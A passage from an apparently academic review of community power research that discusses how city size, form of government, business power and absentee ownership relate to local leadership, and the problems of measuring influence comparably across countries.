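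In *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, Aiken turned the types into a diffusion-of-power scale for the 31 communities. This required a further assumption about how to order the types. The order isn't obvious, because a town with no persistent leadership may have widely dispersed power or hardly any organized power at all.

### Larger cities look more decentralized

City size is the predictor with the most consistent support from planned comparisons. In *Community structure and leadership structure*, a 1972 University of Houston thesis, Lyon compared Clark's study of the 51 cities with a 1972 paper by Michael Grimes, Bonjean and Lineberry. Lyon partly repeated both studies in 39 communities, using their original statistical procedures, and confirmed their main findings, including significant correlations between population and decentralized leadership.

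He nevertheless concluded that demographic and ecological characteristics were poor predictors, and that researchers had perhaps overemphasized them. A characteristic can be significantly correlated with power structure and still predict it poorly. With 39 communities, a correlation of about 0.32 is significant at the 5% level but accounts for only 10% of the variation, so two cities of the same size could still have very different power structures.

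The replication wasn't fully independent, because Grimes sat on the thesis committee. Using the same statistical procedures was sensible for checking the results, but any fault in those procedures would carry over to the replication.

Clark's index may measure decentralization poorly, because it rises with the number of different actors that informants name, and a large city has more organizations to name. Suppose one organization in ten takes part in major decisions everywhere. A city of 60,000 people with 60 organizations has six participants, and a city of 600,000 with 200 organizations has 20. The index would rate the large city as more decentralized, even though the same share of organizations takes part in both. The large city also has 30,000 residents for each participant, compared with 10,000 in the small city, so its residents might reasonably feel further from power.

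In 1976, Grimes, Bonjean, Lyon and Lineberry published an analysis that treated leadership as having several dimensions. Bonjean had argued since the 1960s for separating questions such as whether leaders hold public office, how visible they are, how many issues they influence and how closely they work together. A city's size might affect these differently. The leaders of a large city could be more specialized and less visible to the public than those of a small one, and a single score for centralization would hide the difference. However, using more dimensions requires more tests, such as 20 correlations to relate five features of a city to four dimensions of leadership, and more tests produce more chance findings.

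### A diverse economy and many organizations

Clark expected economic diversity to disperse power. In a town with one dominant industry, the same few executives control most of the jobs and may want the same things from the city. Where banking, shipping, manufacturing and retailing are all important, their leaders have different interests and none can easily dominate the others. Walton's reviews also linked dispersed power with absentee ownership of local firms.

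Diversity is hard to separate from size, because large cities usually have more kinds of industry. Suppose decentralization correlates at 0.40 with population and 0.35 with economic diversity in 51 cities, and that population and diversity correlate with each other at 0.70. Among cities with equally diverse economies, the correlation between population and decentralization would be

(0.40 − 0.35 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.35²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.23

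The same calculation for diversity among cities of equal size gives 0.11. Neither figure is significant, but population and diversity together account for 17% of the variation, which is significant. The data would show that population, diversity, or both matter, but not which.

The number of local organizations is an even more problematic predictor of decentralization. More organizations should mean more potential participants, and the decentralization index is largely a count of organizations that participated, so some relationship between the two is almost guaranteed. A more informative study would test whether having more organizations reduces the number of issues on which the same actors appear, since that doesn't follow automatically.

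### Reformed government and party competition

In the Houston thesis, form of government best predicted how centralized a city's leadership was. Lyon used Lineberry and Fowler's index of reformism, which reflects whether a city has a manager, nonpartisan elections and at-large elections. Leadership was consistently more centralized in the more reformed cities, as Clark had also found.

Power is likely to be more centralized in cities with citywide or nonpartisan elections. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a city's voters and lives mostly in one of five council districts. It can elect one of the five members if each district votes separately, but a united majority can win every seat if the whole city votes for all five. Nonpartisan elections may also weaken the party organizations that would otherwise recruit candidates and bargain for their supporters.

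Some of the correlation may instead come from how the index is calculated. One of the four issues in Clark's interviews was the election of the mayor, and in many cities with a manager, the council chooses the mayor from its own members. Suppose informants in a city name 12 different actors, three of whom appear only in the mayoral election. The city's score is 12/4 = 3. If the council chose the mayor and those three had no part in the choice, the score would fall to 9/4 = 2.25, even if nothing changed on the other three issues. Recalculating the index without the mayoral election would show how much of the correlation depends on that issue.

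The distribution of power may also shape a city's institutions. *Power at the Local Level*, by Domhoff, argues that land-based business elites created the ideology of "good government" and its reforms after workers challenged them through Democratic machines and the Socialist Party between 1870 and 1920. On this account, business leaders who were already powerful changed the rules to stay that way. A correlation from the 1960s can't show whether powerful leaders chose the rules or the rules concentrated power, because both would produce the same pattern. Knowing how centralized each city was before it adopted a new charter would help, but few cities have a usable study from that period.

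California requires nonpartisan elections for city offices, so a city's own elite can't have chosen them. Comparing the Californian cities in Clark's sample with similar cities in other states would therefore rule out local choice as an explanation, but not the many other ways in which California differs, such as having many new cities. The Californian cities also don't provide independent evidence about the effect of nonpartisan elections, because the same state rule applies to all of them.

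Party competition seems to work in the opposite direction from reform. Walton associated it with less concentrated power, which fits Dahl's account of New Haven, where two parties competed. People who lose in one party's coalition can turn to a rival party. But a city with nonpartisan ballots may have no local party competition. If researchers code it as uncompetitive, they are partly measuring its form of government again.

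### What 51 cities can establish

The usual test asks how large a correlation has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. For n cities, the threshold at the 5% level is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is about 2.01 for 51 cities. The result is 0.28, which corresponds to 8% of the variation. Smaller samples need larger correlations. The table shows how often a study would find a significant relationship if there really were one of a given strength.

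| True correlation | 31 cities | 39 cities | 51 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 19% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 37% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.40 | 61% | 72% | 83% |
| Threshold for significance | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

If the true correlation is 0.30, then roughly half the time a study of 31 cities and a study of 51 will differ in whether they find it statistically significant. Much of the apparent conflict between studies like Aiken's and Clark's could therefore be due to chance. Comparing the correlations and their margins of error is more useful than counting which studies found an effect.

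Significant results will also tend to be exaggerated. If the true correlation is 0.20, a positive estimate from a study of 51 cities will be significant only if it is at least 0.08 too high. Journals that prefer significant findings will therefore publish mostly overestimates.

Having many possible explanations makes it harder to separate their effects with only 51 cities. Clark recorded each city's age, income, race, education, occupations and structure of government, and these characteristics overlap. If the other predictors account for 80% of the variation in city size, the margin of error for the separate effect of size is more than twice what it would be if they were unrelated to size. The estimate is then about as precise as one from ten cities where size is unrelated to the other predictors. To solve this, researchers would need more cities rather than more informants or better census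 figures, preferably cities with unusual combinations of characteristics, such as large cities with reformed governments and small ones with strong parties.

City size and form of government remain the best candidates for explaining why power is more centralized in some cities. The evidence for both is stronger than for economic diversity or party competition, but part of each relationship may be an artifact of the index. Neither relationship shows what would happen if a particular city grew or changed its charter.

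### Does business power make a city grow?

Researchers have also studied power as a cause. Aiken's 1970 chapter on the distribution of community power covers both its structural bases and its social consequences. In 1981, Lyon, Lawrence Felice, Ray Perryman and Stephen Parker ran a more specific test of whether business power predicted population growth.

They were testing the sociologist Harvey Molotch's theory of the city as a "growth machine". In Domhoff's account, landowners who profit when more people and firms use their land form the core of a local power structure. Banks, utilities, department stores and the local newspaper join them because they also gain from a larger population. Domhoff quotes a San Jose publisher of the 1950s who was asked why he favored building over the city's orchards and answered, "Trees do not read newspapers". If such coalitions are effective, cities where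 business is more powerful should grow faster.

Lyon and his colleagues found that cities where business had more power grew more afterwards. This is more direct evidence that business power promotes growth than a list of leaders would be, because it connects power to a later outcome. But growth tends to persist, and a growing city may attract ambitious businesses that then become active in local politics. Suppose a city's growth in one decade correlates at 0.70 with its growth in the next, and past growth correlates at 0.40 with business power. Even if business power had no effect, past growth alone would then produce a correlation of 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 between business power and later growth, which is just large enough to be statistically significant with 51 cities.

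Population is also an imperfect measure of growth, because a city that annexes a suburb of 20,000 people grows by 20,000 without anyone moving. Annexation may itself be a victory for business, but it differs from attracting new employers, so researchers should separate the two where they can.

The choice of which businesses to count also matters. In Domhoff's account, manufacturers seldom lead local politics because they sell their products elsewhere and care little about the price of local land. Their power comes from being able to leave, so city officials may lower taxes to keep a factory whose managers never attend a meeting. A measure that combines steel executives with property developers could therefore fail to isolate the group the theory is about, and it could also miss the manufacturers' influence.

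Even if business power does increase a city's growth, it might not increase growth overall. Domhoff argues that local growth determines where new jobs go but doesn't add to the number in the whole economy. If so, a strong coalition in one city gains largely at the expense of other cities, and the gains would mostly cancel out if every city's coalition became stronger.

Finally, researchers need enough cities with weak growth coalitions for comparison. *Political Regimes and Suburban Growth, 1980-1990* (Logan and Crowder 2002) used a survey of community leaders in nearly 300 suburbs and found that pro-growth coalitions were by far the most common type of regime. If these coalitions ran 250 of 300 suburbs, comparing those with the other 50 would be only about as precise as comparing two groups of 83. Pro-growth coalitions were also less likely to dominate in higher-status suburbs, which might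 grow slowly whoever ran them, because land is expensive and residents don't want more neighbors.

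## Measuring the effect of outside ownership on local leadership

Manufacturers can influence a city without taking much part in its politics, and many large plants belong to companies based elsewhere. By the 1950s, sociologists had hypothesized that when a national corporation buys a local firm, the firm's managers stop taking local posts, and the city's economic leaders no longer run the city. On this view, a local owner has a home, business partners and a reputation in the city, and so has reasons to sit on its council or hospital board, while the new manager answers to head office and may soon move to another city. The New York Review of Books quotes Justice William O. Douglas's complaint that "clerks responsible to a superior in a distant place" had replaced resident proprietors.

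To test this, a researcher needs to know who ran the largest firms in each period, who owned those firms, and which of these people held local posts.

### Economic dominants in Cibola

The sociologist Robert Schulze published the best-known test in 1958 and 1961. He studied a small industrial city in Michigan, 30 miles from a much larger one, and called it Cibola. *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City* (Clelland, 1960) describes his method and repeats much of the study in Lansing, the state capital. Clelland and his adviser, William Form, published a comparison of the two cities in 1964.

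Schulze divided Cibola's history from 1823 to 1954 into four periods. He identified the largest businesses in each by number of employees, capital and assessed property value, with a different cut-off for each period. He classed the people in the top posts of these businesses as economic dominants, then counted how many had held public office. Clelland did the same for Lansing from 1859 to 1959.

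| Period | Cibola: dominants | Cibola: share in public office | Lansing: dominants | Lansing: share in public office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1860 | 12 | 83% | – | – |
| 1860–1900 | 21 | 81% | 44 | 73% |
| 1900–1940 | 43 | 28% | 80 | 25% |
| After 1940 | 31 | 23% | 73 | 14% |

Schulze also asked the heads of voluntary associations to name Cibola's outstanding leaders. Only two of the 17 current economic dominants were among those named. He reconstructed recent disputes and found that the reputed leaders had made the decisions, while the dominants had mostly stayed out.

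Cibola is also the city where the reputational and decisional lists matched almost completely in Guseman and Hall's table. Both lists left out nearly all the heads of the largest firms. A researcher who took the match as proof that the lists were complete would have missed these executives, who Schulze thought still had enough power to veto proposals.

### Withdrawal came before outside ownership

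Schulze gave three reasons for the withdrawal: local firms became suppliers to distant manufacturers, outside corporations opened branch plants, and the shared directorships that had connected local businessmen disappeared. Clelland noticed that most of the withdrawal happened before many dominants worked for absentee-owned corporations. In Cibola, the share of dominants in office fell by 53 percentage points after 1900, but only two of the 43 dominants between 1900 and 1940 worked for such corporations. Even if both would otherwise have held office, outside ownership would explain only about five of those points. After 1940, 17 of the 31 dominants worked for absentee-owned corporations, yet the share in office fell by only five more points.

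In Lansing, the share of dominants who held office fell from 55% in 1880–1900 to 18% in 1900–1920. Nine of the 38 dominants in the later period represented absentee-owned firms, but even if none of the nine held office, the share among local dominants was only 24%. The loss of shared directorships can't explain the drop either, because more than four-fifths of all the dominants had business ties with one another until about 1940.

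Clelland attributes the change to the car industry. After Ransom Olds brought his factory back to Lansing in 1901, a new and richer group of businessmen depended on national markets and had less to gain from a seat on the council. This explanation fits the dates better, although many other things also changed around 1900. For example, the city and its companies grew, and running either took more time.

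The growing number of dominants could also have lowered the percentage in office, since a list of 73 people includes less prominent ones than a list of 20. Clelland checked this by raising the cut-offs until each period had about 20 names. The percentage still fell from 85% at the beginning to 10% at the end.

The comparison between local and outside firms within Cibola supports Schulze more. Six of the ten local dominants in the 1950s had held public office, compared with none of the seven who worked for absentee-owned corporations. (These counts are inferred from the percentages Clelland reports.) If ownership made no difference, the chance that all six office-holders would be local is about 2%. But most of the outside firms had arrived recently, so many of their managers must have too, and length of residence could explain some of the difference.

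There was no such difference in Lansing, where six of 24 local dominants and four of 15 from absentee-owned firms had held office. Clelland also reports that 46% of the local dominants and 27% of the others were reputed leaders. But his total of 13 reputed leaders includes four from absentee-owned firms, which leaves nine from local firms, or 38%. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance. Clelland suspected that it came from high turnover at absentee-owned firms, since a manager who leaves after a few years has little time to build a reputation.

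Turnover also affects who gets counted. Clelland left out a few executives who had held their posts for less than five years. Excluding them is reasonable when identifying established business leaders, but it removes some of the managers the hypothesis is about.

Two cities can't show which pattern is more common. Robert French added the small Illinois city of "Cornucopia" in 1970, but three cities are still far too few to separate the effect of ownership from those of size, growth and distance from a metropolis. Following individual firms before and after a sale would be more informative. Suppose the share of firm heads with a civic post falls from 50% to 25% in the ten years after a takeover, and from 50% to 40% over the same years at firms that stay locally owned. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the sale accounts for about 15 points of the 25-point drop.

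### Who represents the firm?

Public office is only one kind of local leadership. Lansing's businessmen moved from government into civic organizations, and 48% of the dominants after 1940 still held a public office or a leading post in one of the main organizations Clelland studied. These businessmen later became less active in the organizations too. The average number of dominants on the Chamber of Commerce board fell from 9.7 in the 1930s to 3.1 in the 1950s.

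The average number of board members who headed one of the largest firms fell by 68%, but these firms had started sending lower-ranking executives. The average number of board members of any rank from these firms fell by only 38%, from 10.4 to 6.5. One large manufacturer told Clelland that it analyzed the range of community activities and assigned people to cover them.

A study of individuals would describe this as withdrawal, while a study of organizations would find the same companies on the same boards. The better description depends on whether the junior executives could commit the company to anything. A public relations officer who has to ask for instructions before every vote is a weaker participant than the owner who previously held the seat.

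### Projects in Bigtown and disputes in Cibola

In 1956, Roland Pellegrin and Charles Coates reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Schulze. They interviewed people in a large southern city they called Bigtown and found that absentee-owned corporations had great influence over civic affairs. The corporations' executives used this influence by backing or refusing to back projects. According to Clelland, they had filled a vacuum more than they had sought this role.

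The choice of issues may explain much of the disagreement. In Cibola, Schulze relied mainly on two bitter political disputes, over revising the city charter and annexing surrounding land. In Bigtown, Pellegrin and Coates studied civic projects and organizations, and did not examine how the city settled political controversies. Executives who support hospitals but avoid elections would look powerful in the Bigtown study but absent from the Cibola one.

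Clelland found both kinds of behavior in Lansing. His informants considered a fund-raising drive for the local hospitals the most important recent issue. The manager of an absentee-owned publishing company started it after getting a promise of support from the general manager of "U.S. Motors", another absentee-owned firm. U.S. Motors gave $750,000. Its manager also wanted the drive to include an osteopathic hospital that many of his workers used, and that was enough to get it included. Informants ranked the two managers among the city's top three leaders.

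U.S. Motors behaved differently on annexation. A local official said the company wanted the city to annex two districts where it had plants, but was afraid of antagonizing the residents. It was willing to pay for a study that would appear under the Chamber of Commerce's name. A decisional study limited to annexation would probably have recorded the company as neutral.

### Three reasons for staying out

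A manager may take no part in a dispute because he doesn't care about the result, because he cares but wants to avoid controversy, or because officials already do what the company wants for fear of losing it. He would be missing from a list of participants in all three cases, but they have very different implications for who has power.

Showing that managers have lost interest requires evidence about what they want. Before a decision, a researcher could ask them which result they would prefer and what it would be worth to the company. Managers who have lost interest should have no strong preference and be as inactive in private as in public. One of Lansing's public leaders, who managed a middle-sized firm, said that local government was not important enough for business to bother with unless it interfered. The absence of the smaller absentee-owned firms from all 11 issues Clelland reconstructed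 seems to support this, but the smaller local dominants were absent too, so a firm's size may matter more than its ownership.

If managers are avoiding controversy, they should have clear preferences, take part in popular projects and go quiet when a subject becomes contentious. Internal instructions are particularly good evidence of this. *Company Towns, 1956* (Time, 1956) reported that Shell told employees at its new refinery in Anacortes, Washington, to "be helpful but go slow" in civic activities. In Lansing, six of the public leaders brought up U.S. Motors' policy of non-interference without being asked. Three of them worked for the company, so some of what they said was probably public relations, but the annexation case shows that the company kept quiet about something it wanted.

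A firm's threat to leave is harder to observe because the firm may never state it. Officials may make concessions to keep an employer that has never asked for them. *Park Place and Main Street* (1984), Friedland and Palmer's review of research on business and urban power, discusses why firms may have power without taking part in local politics.

A Lansing councilman told Clelland that the council would do anything for three large manufacturers and had rezoned land for them. A threat by the companies to leave would produce this behavior, but the councilman didn't mention one. Nine in ten council members came from business, professional, sales or clerical jobs, and they may simply have agreed with the companies. An officer of one of the three companies complained that the city handled industrial zoning poorly, so the council wasn't as obliging as the councilman claimed.

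To tell whether officials make concessions because they fear a firm will leave or because they agree with it, researchers could compare firms that can move easily, such as a parts warehouse, with firms that can't, such as a quarry. If the threat of leaving matters, the warehouse should get better terms than the quarry from officials with similar views, even if neither manager is involved in politics. Researchers could also ask officials what they expected to happen if they refused, and check whether concessions increase after a company announces it is considering other sites.

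Companies that haven't yet moved to a city are a useful case because they have no local leaders to persuade officials for them. *The Geography of Giving*, a working paper by Card, Hallock and Moretti (2008), reports that Boeing received $50 million in tax abatements, about $100,000 per job, to move its headquarters to Chicago. No list of Chicago's civic leaders before the move would have identified Boeing as influential. However, the deal doesn't prove that Boeing forced the city into it, since officials may have thought the headquarters was worth the price.

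### What a city loses with a headquarters

Later researchers have looked less at public office and more at civic organizations and charities. *Civic Elites and Corporate Delocalization* (Heying 1997) presents evidence from Atlanta and other cities that business elites had become less engaged, and connects this with companies' weakening ties to any one place. Heying expected mergers of banks and utilities to reduce engagement further. This was plausible because banks and utilities had been unusually dependent on local growth, but he presented it as speculation.

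Outside ownership can't fully explain the decline in corporate leadership. Brookings (2006) examined business-led civic organizations in 19 metropolitan areas and found that even chief executives, who run their companies rather than manage branches, had less freedom to commit company resources than in the past, and much less time. As firms moved to the suburbs, the organizations also turned from the city to the wider region, so a study confined to the city would count some of this shift as withdrawal. *Corporate Citizenship and Urban Problem Solving* (2016) notes that writers generally acknowledge the decline in corporate leadership, but relatively little empirical research has examined it.

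The evidence on charitable giving is much better. Card, Hallock and Moretti's *The geography of giving* (2010) combined data on the locations of publicly traded companies' head offices and the income of local charities. It estimated that attracting or keeping a headquarters brings local nonprofits $3–10 million a year. Their earlier working paper, covering 147 cities, put the figure at about $10 million for an average firm.

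Most of the increase comes from the city having more highly paid people, not from company gifts. A rough calculation in the working paper shows why this is plausible. A large company might give $4 million a year in cash to charities in its headquarters city. If its top managers together earn $250 million and give 3% of it to nonreligious charities, they add $7.5 million.

Yörük, Oxley and Harrison (2025), in *Corporate Presence and Charitable Giving*, extended this research to 347 metropolitan areas from 1998 to 2020. They followed the same areas over time, which let them account for lasting differences between areas. Each additional headquarters raised local giving by about $8.2 million a year, and each extra $1,000 in the market value of local companies raised it by about 80 cents. Both figures are within the ranges Card and colleagues published, although inflation makes the dollar amount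 per headquarters less comparable. The two studies also define a move differently, so a company that goes from Manhattan to Newark counts as leaving the city only in the earlier study.

These results support the idea that losing a headquarters weakens local civic life, but they test the ownership hypothesis imperfectly because both studies count only publicly traded companies. If a national corporation buys a private family firm, which is close to what Schulze had in mind, the data don't show the city losing a headquarters.

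Charitable giving is also different from leadership, since a retired executive may give generously and never attend a meeting. *Golfing Alone?*, which covers 100 American cities between 1987 and 2002, gets a little closer to leadership by examining the organizations themselves. It finds that nonprofits grew more where there were more corporations, and that the effect was strongest for cultural and educational institutions oriented to the elite. Losing headquarters might therefore hurt a symphony more than a food bank. Yörük and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yang in which headquarters moves affected elections in both the places companies left and those they moved to. None of this evidence shows who fills the vacant seats on local boards.

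Giving can itself be a way to get influence without holding office. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2020) tested this in national politics by matching grants from the foundations of Fortune 500 and S&P 500 companies with congressional committee assignments, to see whether the money followed politicians who mattered to the company's profits. A city version could compare the timing of grants with zoning and tax decisions. If a plant's gifts to a council member's favorite charities rise shortly before a vote on its permit, generosity and an attempt to influence the vote are both likely explanations.

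### Finding control from outside the city

Lists of local leaders usually include only people who live, work or hold posts in the city, so they can miss the person who has the power to close its largest plant. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC, 1964) made this point in a research memo for its civil rights workers. It explained that the local manager of an International Paper plant couldn't threaten the town's leaders with removing the plant, because that decision wasn't his to make. Someone trying to change the company's behavior would need to put pressure on head office.

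In Lansing in the late 1950s, absentee-owned firms paid about 30% of the city's property tax. The general manager of U.S. Motors was near the top of the reputational list, but the list doesn't show how much of his standing came from decisions he could make himself. Clelland reconstructed the $750,000 hospital gift from interviews with Lansing's public leaders. A researcher would have to ask who in the company approved the gift to find out whether the manager decided on it or only passed on a request.

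For each large employer, a study could record who has the final say on closing or expanding the plant, on local donations above a certain amount, and on taking a public position. It could then list any outside decision makers separately, so that they don't distort the agreement rate between lists of local leaders. This would be consistent with Pappi's rule for drawing the boundary of a network. Given and Mitchell took a step in this direction in rural Ohio by asking which local organizations had headquarters elsewhere.

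Written records will seldom be enough. Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, points out that much of local politics depends on tacit understandings that formal sources barely document. An unspoken fear of losing an employer is a good example. Interviews with former plant managers may be more useful, since these managers know what head office allowed them to do and have less reason to protect the company.

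Researchers shouldn't assume that an outside owner controls a community just because it could. In the Indiana community that Lewis restudied, outside corporations had less influence than other studies had suggested. A head office with plants in 50 cities may pay little attention to any of them, which may leave a local manager with more freedom than his rank implies.

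## Using one instrument in several countries

People who work outside a city may control its largest plant, and in many countries outsiders also control its mayor. This makes answers hard to compare when researchers ask the same questions about local power in several countries. For example, residents may elect the mayor of one city, while a ruling party in the capital picks the mayor of another and can dismiss him. Informants in both cities may call the mayor the most influential person in town. The elected mayor's influence is his own, at least until the next election, but the appointed mayor may have only as much as his superiors allow.

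Measurement equivalence is the condition that a question or score means the same thing in every place compared. In a reputational survey, it requires that people with equal influence get the same score, on average, in every country:

E(score | true influence, country 1) = E(score | true influence, country 2)

Suppose informants in the second country name office-holders more readily because offices are so visible there:

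country 1: percentage naming a leader = 10 + 8 × influence

country 2: percentage naming a leader = 34 + 8 × influence

If half the informants name a leader, his influence is 5 in the first country and 2 in the second. The order of leaders within each country is still correct, but comparisons between the countries are not. If the 8 also differed, researchers could not even compare the gaps between leaders in one country with those in the other.

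### The same questions in El Paso and Ciudad Juárez

D'Antonio (1958), in *National Images of Business and Political Elites in Two Border Cities*, asked the same questions in El Paso, Texas, and Ciudad Juárez, across the Rio Grande in Mexico. In 1954–55 he interviewed 89 people in El Paso and 82 in Juárez, in whichever language they preferred. He asked who was most influential in local government and politics, and separately who the most influential businessmen were.

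Each city's business list included five bankers and 13 industrialists, but 17 of the 38 business leaders interviewed in El Paso ran firms with more than 200 employees, compared with two of the 37 in Juárez.

The two cities' lists of political leaders are very different. Eight of El Paso's 21 political leaders were current or former judges, prosecutors or county sheriffs, compared with none of the 23 in Juárez. If such people were equally common among leaders in both cities, chance would put all eight on the El Paso list about once in 900 times. Thirteen of the Juárez leaders came from the executive branch, including six state or federal officials, one of them the governor of Chihuahua. Twelve of the 13 still held office. El Paso had six leaders from the executive branch, four of whom had left their posts.

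Respondents in both cities named the mayor most often, 63 of the 69 who answered in Juárez and 38 of 73 in El Paso. The difference may overstate the Juárez mayor's relative power because, in D'Antonio's account, power in Mexico was passed down from the president to the state governors and then to local officials. The ruling party had given the mayor his office, and many respondents expected him to have no political influence once he left it. Most people in El Paso expected their mayor to remain influential for years. Soon after the fieldwork, the president removed the governor of Chihuahua, and the governor's relatives and friends lost the posts he had given them.

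The high count in Juárez therefore shows mainly that informants agreed on where authority lay. They agreed less in El Paso, where influential people often held no office. An inner group of eight or ten, known as the Kingmakers, led a committee of about 100 business and professional leaders that backed candidates there. When the committee's winning candidate for mayor fell ill before taking office, the city council had the legal power to choose a replacement. It chose the man the committee wanted, a former president of the Chamber of Commerce.

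In Juárez, business leaders and the city government were openly hostile to each other. Only two of the 22 political leaders interviewed belonged to the Chamber of Commerce, compared with 13 of 19 in El Paso. The hostility also affected the answers. One leading Juárez businessman, whom D'Antonio asked to judge the lists, could not bring himself to credit any of the officials with influence. Other leaders also seem to have left out their opponents.

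In a divided city, people may get few nominations because they are disliked. One remedy is to count each camp's nominations separately and put most trust in names that both camps give. In Juárez, only two businessmen got the votes of more than half the political leaders, and both were bankers who had stayed neutral.

### One procedure in six cities

D'Antonio later worked with William Form, Charles Loomis and Eugene Erickson on a larger comparison of cities near the border. Erickson reports on six of them in *The Reputational Technique in a Cross-Community Perspective*. Fieldworkers asked knowledgeable people in each city to name about 50 people who could and did start, block or help resolve issues that mattered to the whole community. In Tucson they asked 21 people, including editors, church officials and the director of a labor union. The people named most often formed lists of 22 to 45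 leaders. The researchers interviewed as many of these leaders as they could and asked each to choose the ten most influential.

The procedure differed in El Paso and Juárez. D'Antonio had already produced lists for both cities, so the researchers asked a few of his best informants to update them instead of starting again.

In the table, the "top group" is the 10 to 12 people with the most votes for general influence. The shares in government are calculated from Erickson's counts.

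| City | People named | In government posts | Share in government | Average years of schooling | Average age | Leading hospital choices also in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 36 | 2 | 6% | 14.7 | 55 | 9 of 10 |
| El Paso | 62 | 7 | 11% | 14.8 | 54 | 6 of 11 |
| Tucson | 44 | 2 | 5% | 15.1 | 59 | 4 of 10 |
| Las Cruces | 49 | 2 | 4% | 16.2 | 49 | 6 of 10 |
| Juárez | 86 | 9 | 10% | 14.0 | 46 | 7 of 13 |
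| Tijuana | 62 | 9 | 15% | 13.1 | 52 | 8 of 13 |

The leaders of the six cities resembled one another more than they resembled other residents. Most were married men with white-collar fathers, and business was the most common occupation in every city. All 25 Juárez leaders whose schooling is known had at least seven years of it, compared with 11% of the city's adults. Informants named no women in San Diego, Juárez or Tijuana, and only a few in the other cities. People with Spanish surnames made up 39% of El Paso's adults but only two of the 45 leaders whose background Erickson could classify.

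This is good evidence that the method finds a similar kind of person in both countries. It doesn't show that these people had power, because informants who confuse power with social standing would produce much the same profile.

Erickson expected government to have a larger place in the Mexican cities than in the American ones. Nine people in government were named in each Mexican city, compared with between two and seven in each American city. But the researchers collected more names in Juárez than anywhere else, and the share in government there was about the same as in El Paso. The coding may understate the difference, because the researchers used a separate category in Mexico for "active politicians" who claimed no other occupation, and counted them as miscellaneous rather than government.

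The question about religion shows how identical wording can fail to produce comparable answers across countries. In Juárez, 18 of 23 leaders said they were Catholic, but 15 of 22 in Tijuana said they had no religious affiliation. Erickson had warned that the answer might be political in Mexico, because the ruling party had an anticlerical tradition and its main rival was close to the Church. In the United States, naming no church revealed less about a leader's politics.

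Erickson also examined whether general influence differs from influence on a single subject. Before seeing the list of leaders, respondents said whom they would choose to decide on a major hospital project. Between 40% and 90% of the people they chose most often were also in the top group for general influence, far more than chance would produce. Erickson concludes that the two kinds of influence cannot be distinguished. The overlap does show that they are related, but the conclusion goes too far, at least for Tucson, where six of the ten leading hospital choices were outside the top group.

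The hospital question may not have been equivalent in the two cities either, because it asked for people whom nearly everyone would accept. In El Paso those might be the usual leaders. In Juárez, officials and businessmen had failed a few years earlier to cooperate even on school lunches, so the acceptable people might be those who had stayed out of the quarrel.

### El Paso again in 1958

Erickson also used the updated El Paso list to check whether reputations lasted. In 1954–55, 70 people had qualified for the political list, the business list or both. Erickson compared the scores of the 34 people who were still active and whom informants named in both surveys. Votes for general influence in 1958 correlated at 0.58 with the earlier business votes and at 0.30 with the earlier political votes. Together, the two earlier scores accounted for 47% of the variation in the 1958 votes. Seven of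 the 12 highest scorers in the first survey were among the 11 highest in the second, compared with about four expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence of the technique's reliability than Erickson thought. The second list started from the first, so people already on it had an advantage. The correlations also leave out everyone who retired or dropped off the list. One of the "retired" was a county judge who had lost an election, which is the kind of change the comparison should count.

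Erickson noticed that people's influence largely rose or fell when they gained or lost political office. That fits the lower correlation for political votes, though with 34 people the gap between 0.58 and 0.30 could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, a reputational survey of politicians goes out of date faster than one of businessmen, and presumably faster still in a country where the president can replace a whole network of officials at once.

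### Business leaders in Seattle, Bristol, Córdoba and Lima

The sociologist Delbert Miller made the best-known transatlantic comparison. In 1958 he published studies of Seattle ("Pacific City") and Bristol ("English City") that used a procedure based on Hunter's. Businessmen predominated among the most influential people in Seattle but not in Bristol, where the city council was much more important in decision-making.

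Miller offered two explanations. One was that business had less prestige in England than law, medicine or the universities, so people were less inclined to look to businessmen for leadership. The other was that local government differed. Seattle's council had nine members, elected at large without party labels, while Bristol's had more than 100 members and organized parties, including a strong Labour group.

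A comparison of two cities can't show which explanation is right. If the council gave other groups real power, the survey's lower count of businessmen in Bristol reflects a difference in power, but if English informants thought less of business, they may have overlooked some businessmen who had influence. Following the same kinds of decisions in both cities would help distinguish these possibilities.

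In *International community power structures*, Miller (1970) extended the comparison to Córdoba in Argentina and Lima in Peru. The Church, the army and political leaders were more prominent in Córdoba than in Seattle, so business was one of several groups with a claim to local leadership. Lima raises a further problem because it is a national capital. A minister who lives there may be influential in the city because of his national office, and Seattle has nobody comparable.

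The same complication arose in San José, the capital of Costa Rica. Edwards found that influential people there denied that any single small group made all the important decisions, or that leaders decided things privately and in their own interests. The general public tended to believe both claims. A researcher who interviewed leaders in one country and ordinary residents in another could easily mistake this difference for a difference between the countries.

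### Making different questions comparable

*Values and the Active Community* (1971) compared local leaders in India, Poland, the United States and Yugoslavia. The comparison was harder because the four countries differed in wealth, party system and ownership of the economy. Philip Jacob and his colleagues studied about 30 communities in each country and questioned roughly 4,000 leaders in all, most of whom held local posts. They asked about values such as economic development, equality, participation and avoiding conflict, and tested whether the leaders' values helped to explain how active a community was.

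Activeness covered both how far a community raised and used resources on its own initiative and how far residents took part in common efforts. The same figure can't measure this in every country. A low local budget might show an inactive town in the United States, but in Poland it might only reflect what the national plan allowed.

Two members of the project, Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune, worked out a way to combine identical questions with country-specific ones. The researcher starts with a common core of a few questions that have the same meaning in every country and checks that the answers correlate. The researcher can then add a country's own questions to its scale if they correlate with the core. For example, joining a voluntary association might indicate participation in the United States, while unpaid work on a village road might do so in India. Each activity could count toward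 its country's scale if people there who scored high on the core also tended to do it.

This approach is more sensible than insisting on identical wording, but it depends on the core questions meaning the same thing in each country. If they mean something different in Poland, the Polish questions that correlate with them will repeat the error. Researchers also need enough answers in each country to estimate the correlations well.

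A second adjustment is to measure each community against others in the same country:

standard score = (community's figure − national average) / national standard deviation

If an Indian town and a Polish town both score 1.5, both are unusually active for their country. The researcher can then ask whether leaders' values predict activeness within each country. But every country's average is now zero, so these scores can't show whether Polish towns are more active than Indian ones.

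### Surveys of mayors and administrators

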